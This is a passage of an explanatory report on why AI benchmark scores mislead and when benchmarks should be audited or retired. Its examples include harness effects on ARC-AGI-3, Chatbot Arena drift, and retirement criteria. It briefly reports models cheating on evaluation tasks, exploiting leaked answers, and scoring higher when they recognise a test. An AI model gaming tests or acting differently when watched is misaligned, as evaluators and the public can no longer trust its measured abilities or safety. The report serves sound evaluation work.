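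METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is sensible for measuring how much honest work a model will complete, but it may understate dangerous abilities, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result.

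#### The effect of test software

Scores can also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games whose rules and goals a model has to work out by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the benchmark's operator, ARC Prize, reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses features designed by OpenAI.

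The difference is mainly memory. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company had noticed the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff read the model's attempts and saw that it had to work out each game again after every move. With the two memory settings switched on, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

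OpenAI argues that tests should use the same settings as its products, while ARC Prize wants the same minimal harness for every company. OpenAI's approach is more useful to someone who will use its software, and ARC Prize's is more useful to someone comparing companies' models. But a common harness can handicap models trained to work with different memory features.

The clear mistake is comparing scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely published comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW had also printed it without a caveat. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large gain.

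#### Reviewing transcripts and settings

Evaluators can check a benchmark after adoption by reading transcripts and rerunning some models with different settings. A review may also show that a problem hardly matters. For example, Anthropic revised its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved search for unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The search found three more cases in the single-agent results, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. It found 11 in the multi-agent results, but the model still solved eight of those problems when Anthropic reran them with the leaked answers blocked.

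Reading 500 successful attempts at a benchmark, at 20 minutes each, would take about 170 hours. A language model can pick out suspicious attempts first, but someone should also read a random sample of the rest to see what it missed. Reruns can be expensive. A single evaluation of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $17,000 to $50,000, depending on the harness and the amount of reasoning.

Even an unchanged scoring formula can stop working when the tasks change. On Chatbot Arena, Russian prompts grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that leaves the Arena keeps a score based on the prompts used while it was there, and its old contests still affect other models' scores. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, removing one of four models halfway through a similar shift in prompts changed the final ranking. The simulation shows only that the problem can occur. Someone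 with the vote data could check for it in a few hours by recalculating the ranking from recent votes.

### Old scores used for new claims

A benchmark can also fail because people begin to use it for something else, even if the models and the test stay the same. Suppose a company adopts a set of 300 harmful requests to compare models. One model refuses 99% and another 90%, which is good evidence that the first refuses more requests of this kind. The company's next model refuses all 300, and the company cites the result in a brochure as proof that the model is safe.

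The new claim needs much stronger evidence. Even if the requests are a random sample of what users will ask, a perfect score on 300 items can't rule out a failure rate of 1%. At a million such requests a year, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 harmful answers. And if awareness of the test raises two models' scores by five points each, the ranking is still right, but neither score is a reliable estimate of safety in use.

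As with BBQ, warnings from a benchmark's developers may not prevent this. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove that a model had general human-level intelligence, and it had to repeat the point after Astra's result. Comparing the new claim with the tasks again takes less than an hour, but noticing that the claim has changed is harder. An organisation can make such changes easier to notice by recording the approved claim next to the score and naming someone who must agree to any other use.

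### Expiry dates, new audits and retirement

BetterBench has no criteria for retirement. Reuel and colleagues ask only that an unmaintained benchmark carry a notice saying it has been retired.

In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) list seven reasons to withdraw a benchmark: saturation, contamination, unbalanced data, a high rate of labelling errors, a task that no longer matters, a design that rests on outdated assumptions, and labels whose meaning has changed. They give no thresholds and prefer to let precedents build up, as in case law. This is flexible, but it lets a company argue that a benchmark it favours isn't flawed enough to withdraw.

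Companies have a reason to argue this way, since withdrawing a benchmark can undermine their earlier claims. San Joaquin and colleagues would therefore also let governments, industry bodies and public-interest groups withdraw a benchmark, and would let its developers appeal. They suggest that the EU's AI Office could publish a list of withdrawn benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, and that companies would have to update their models' documentation.

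An expiry date deals with the same problem. After that date, a score no longer counts as evidence for the approved claim until someone audits the benchmark again. The rate of progress gives a rough idea of when to set the date. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 57 points in eight months, or about seven points a month. If a benchmark's scores are trustworthy only up to 75%, a leading score of 40% would reach that limit in five months at the same rate, so an annual review would come too late. Progress is rarely that steady, so some events should trigger an earlier audit.

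| Event | What to check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise much faster than on similar benchmarks | fresh held-out items | hundreds of hours of writing |
| A new model recognises tests more often | behaviour in deployment | access to logs, and thousands of sessions for rare behaviour |
| Someone finds cheating, or models start to solve the longest tasks | transcripts | days or weeks of reading |
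| The harness or its settings change | older models, rerun with the new settings | computing |
| Someone cites the score for a new claim | the match between claim and tasks | under an hour |

*The costs are rough estimates.*

An audit can justify fixing part of a benchmark rather than retiring all of it. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a study that found errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked in MMLU, but estimated an error rate of 6.49% for MMLU as a whole. The obvious response is to withdraw or repair the virology questions and give the corrected benchmark a new version number, so that nobody compares scores from the two versions by mistake.

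Frequent changes do make it harder to follow progress over several years. A company could also use an expiry date as an excuse to drop a test on which its new model does badly. Setting the date and the events in advance makes that more difficult, and so does running the old and new versions on the same few models before the switch. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend that developers write a retirement plan when they create a benchmark, including how they will archive its data and code. Researchers can then still use the retired version to study past results.
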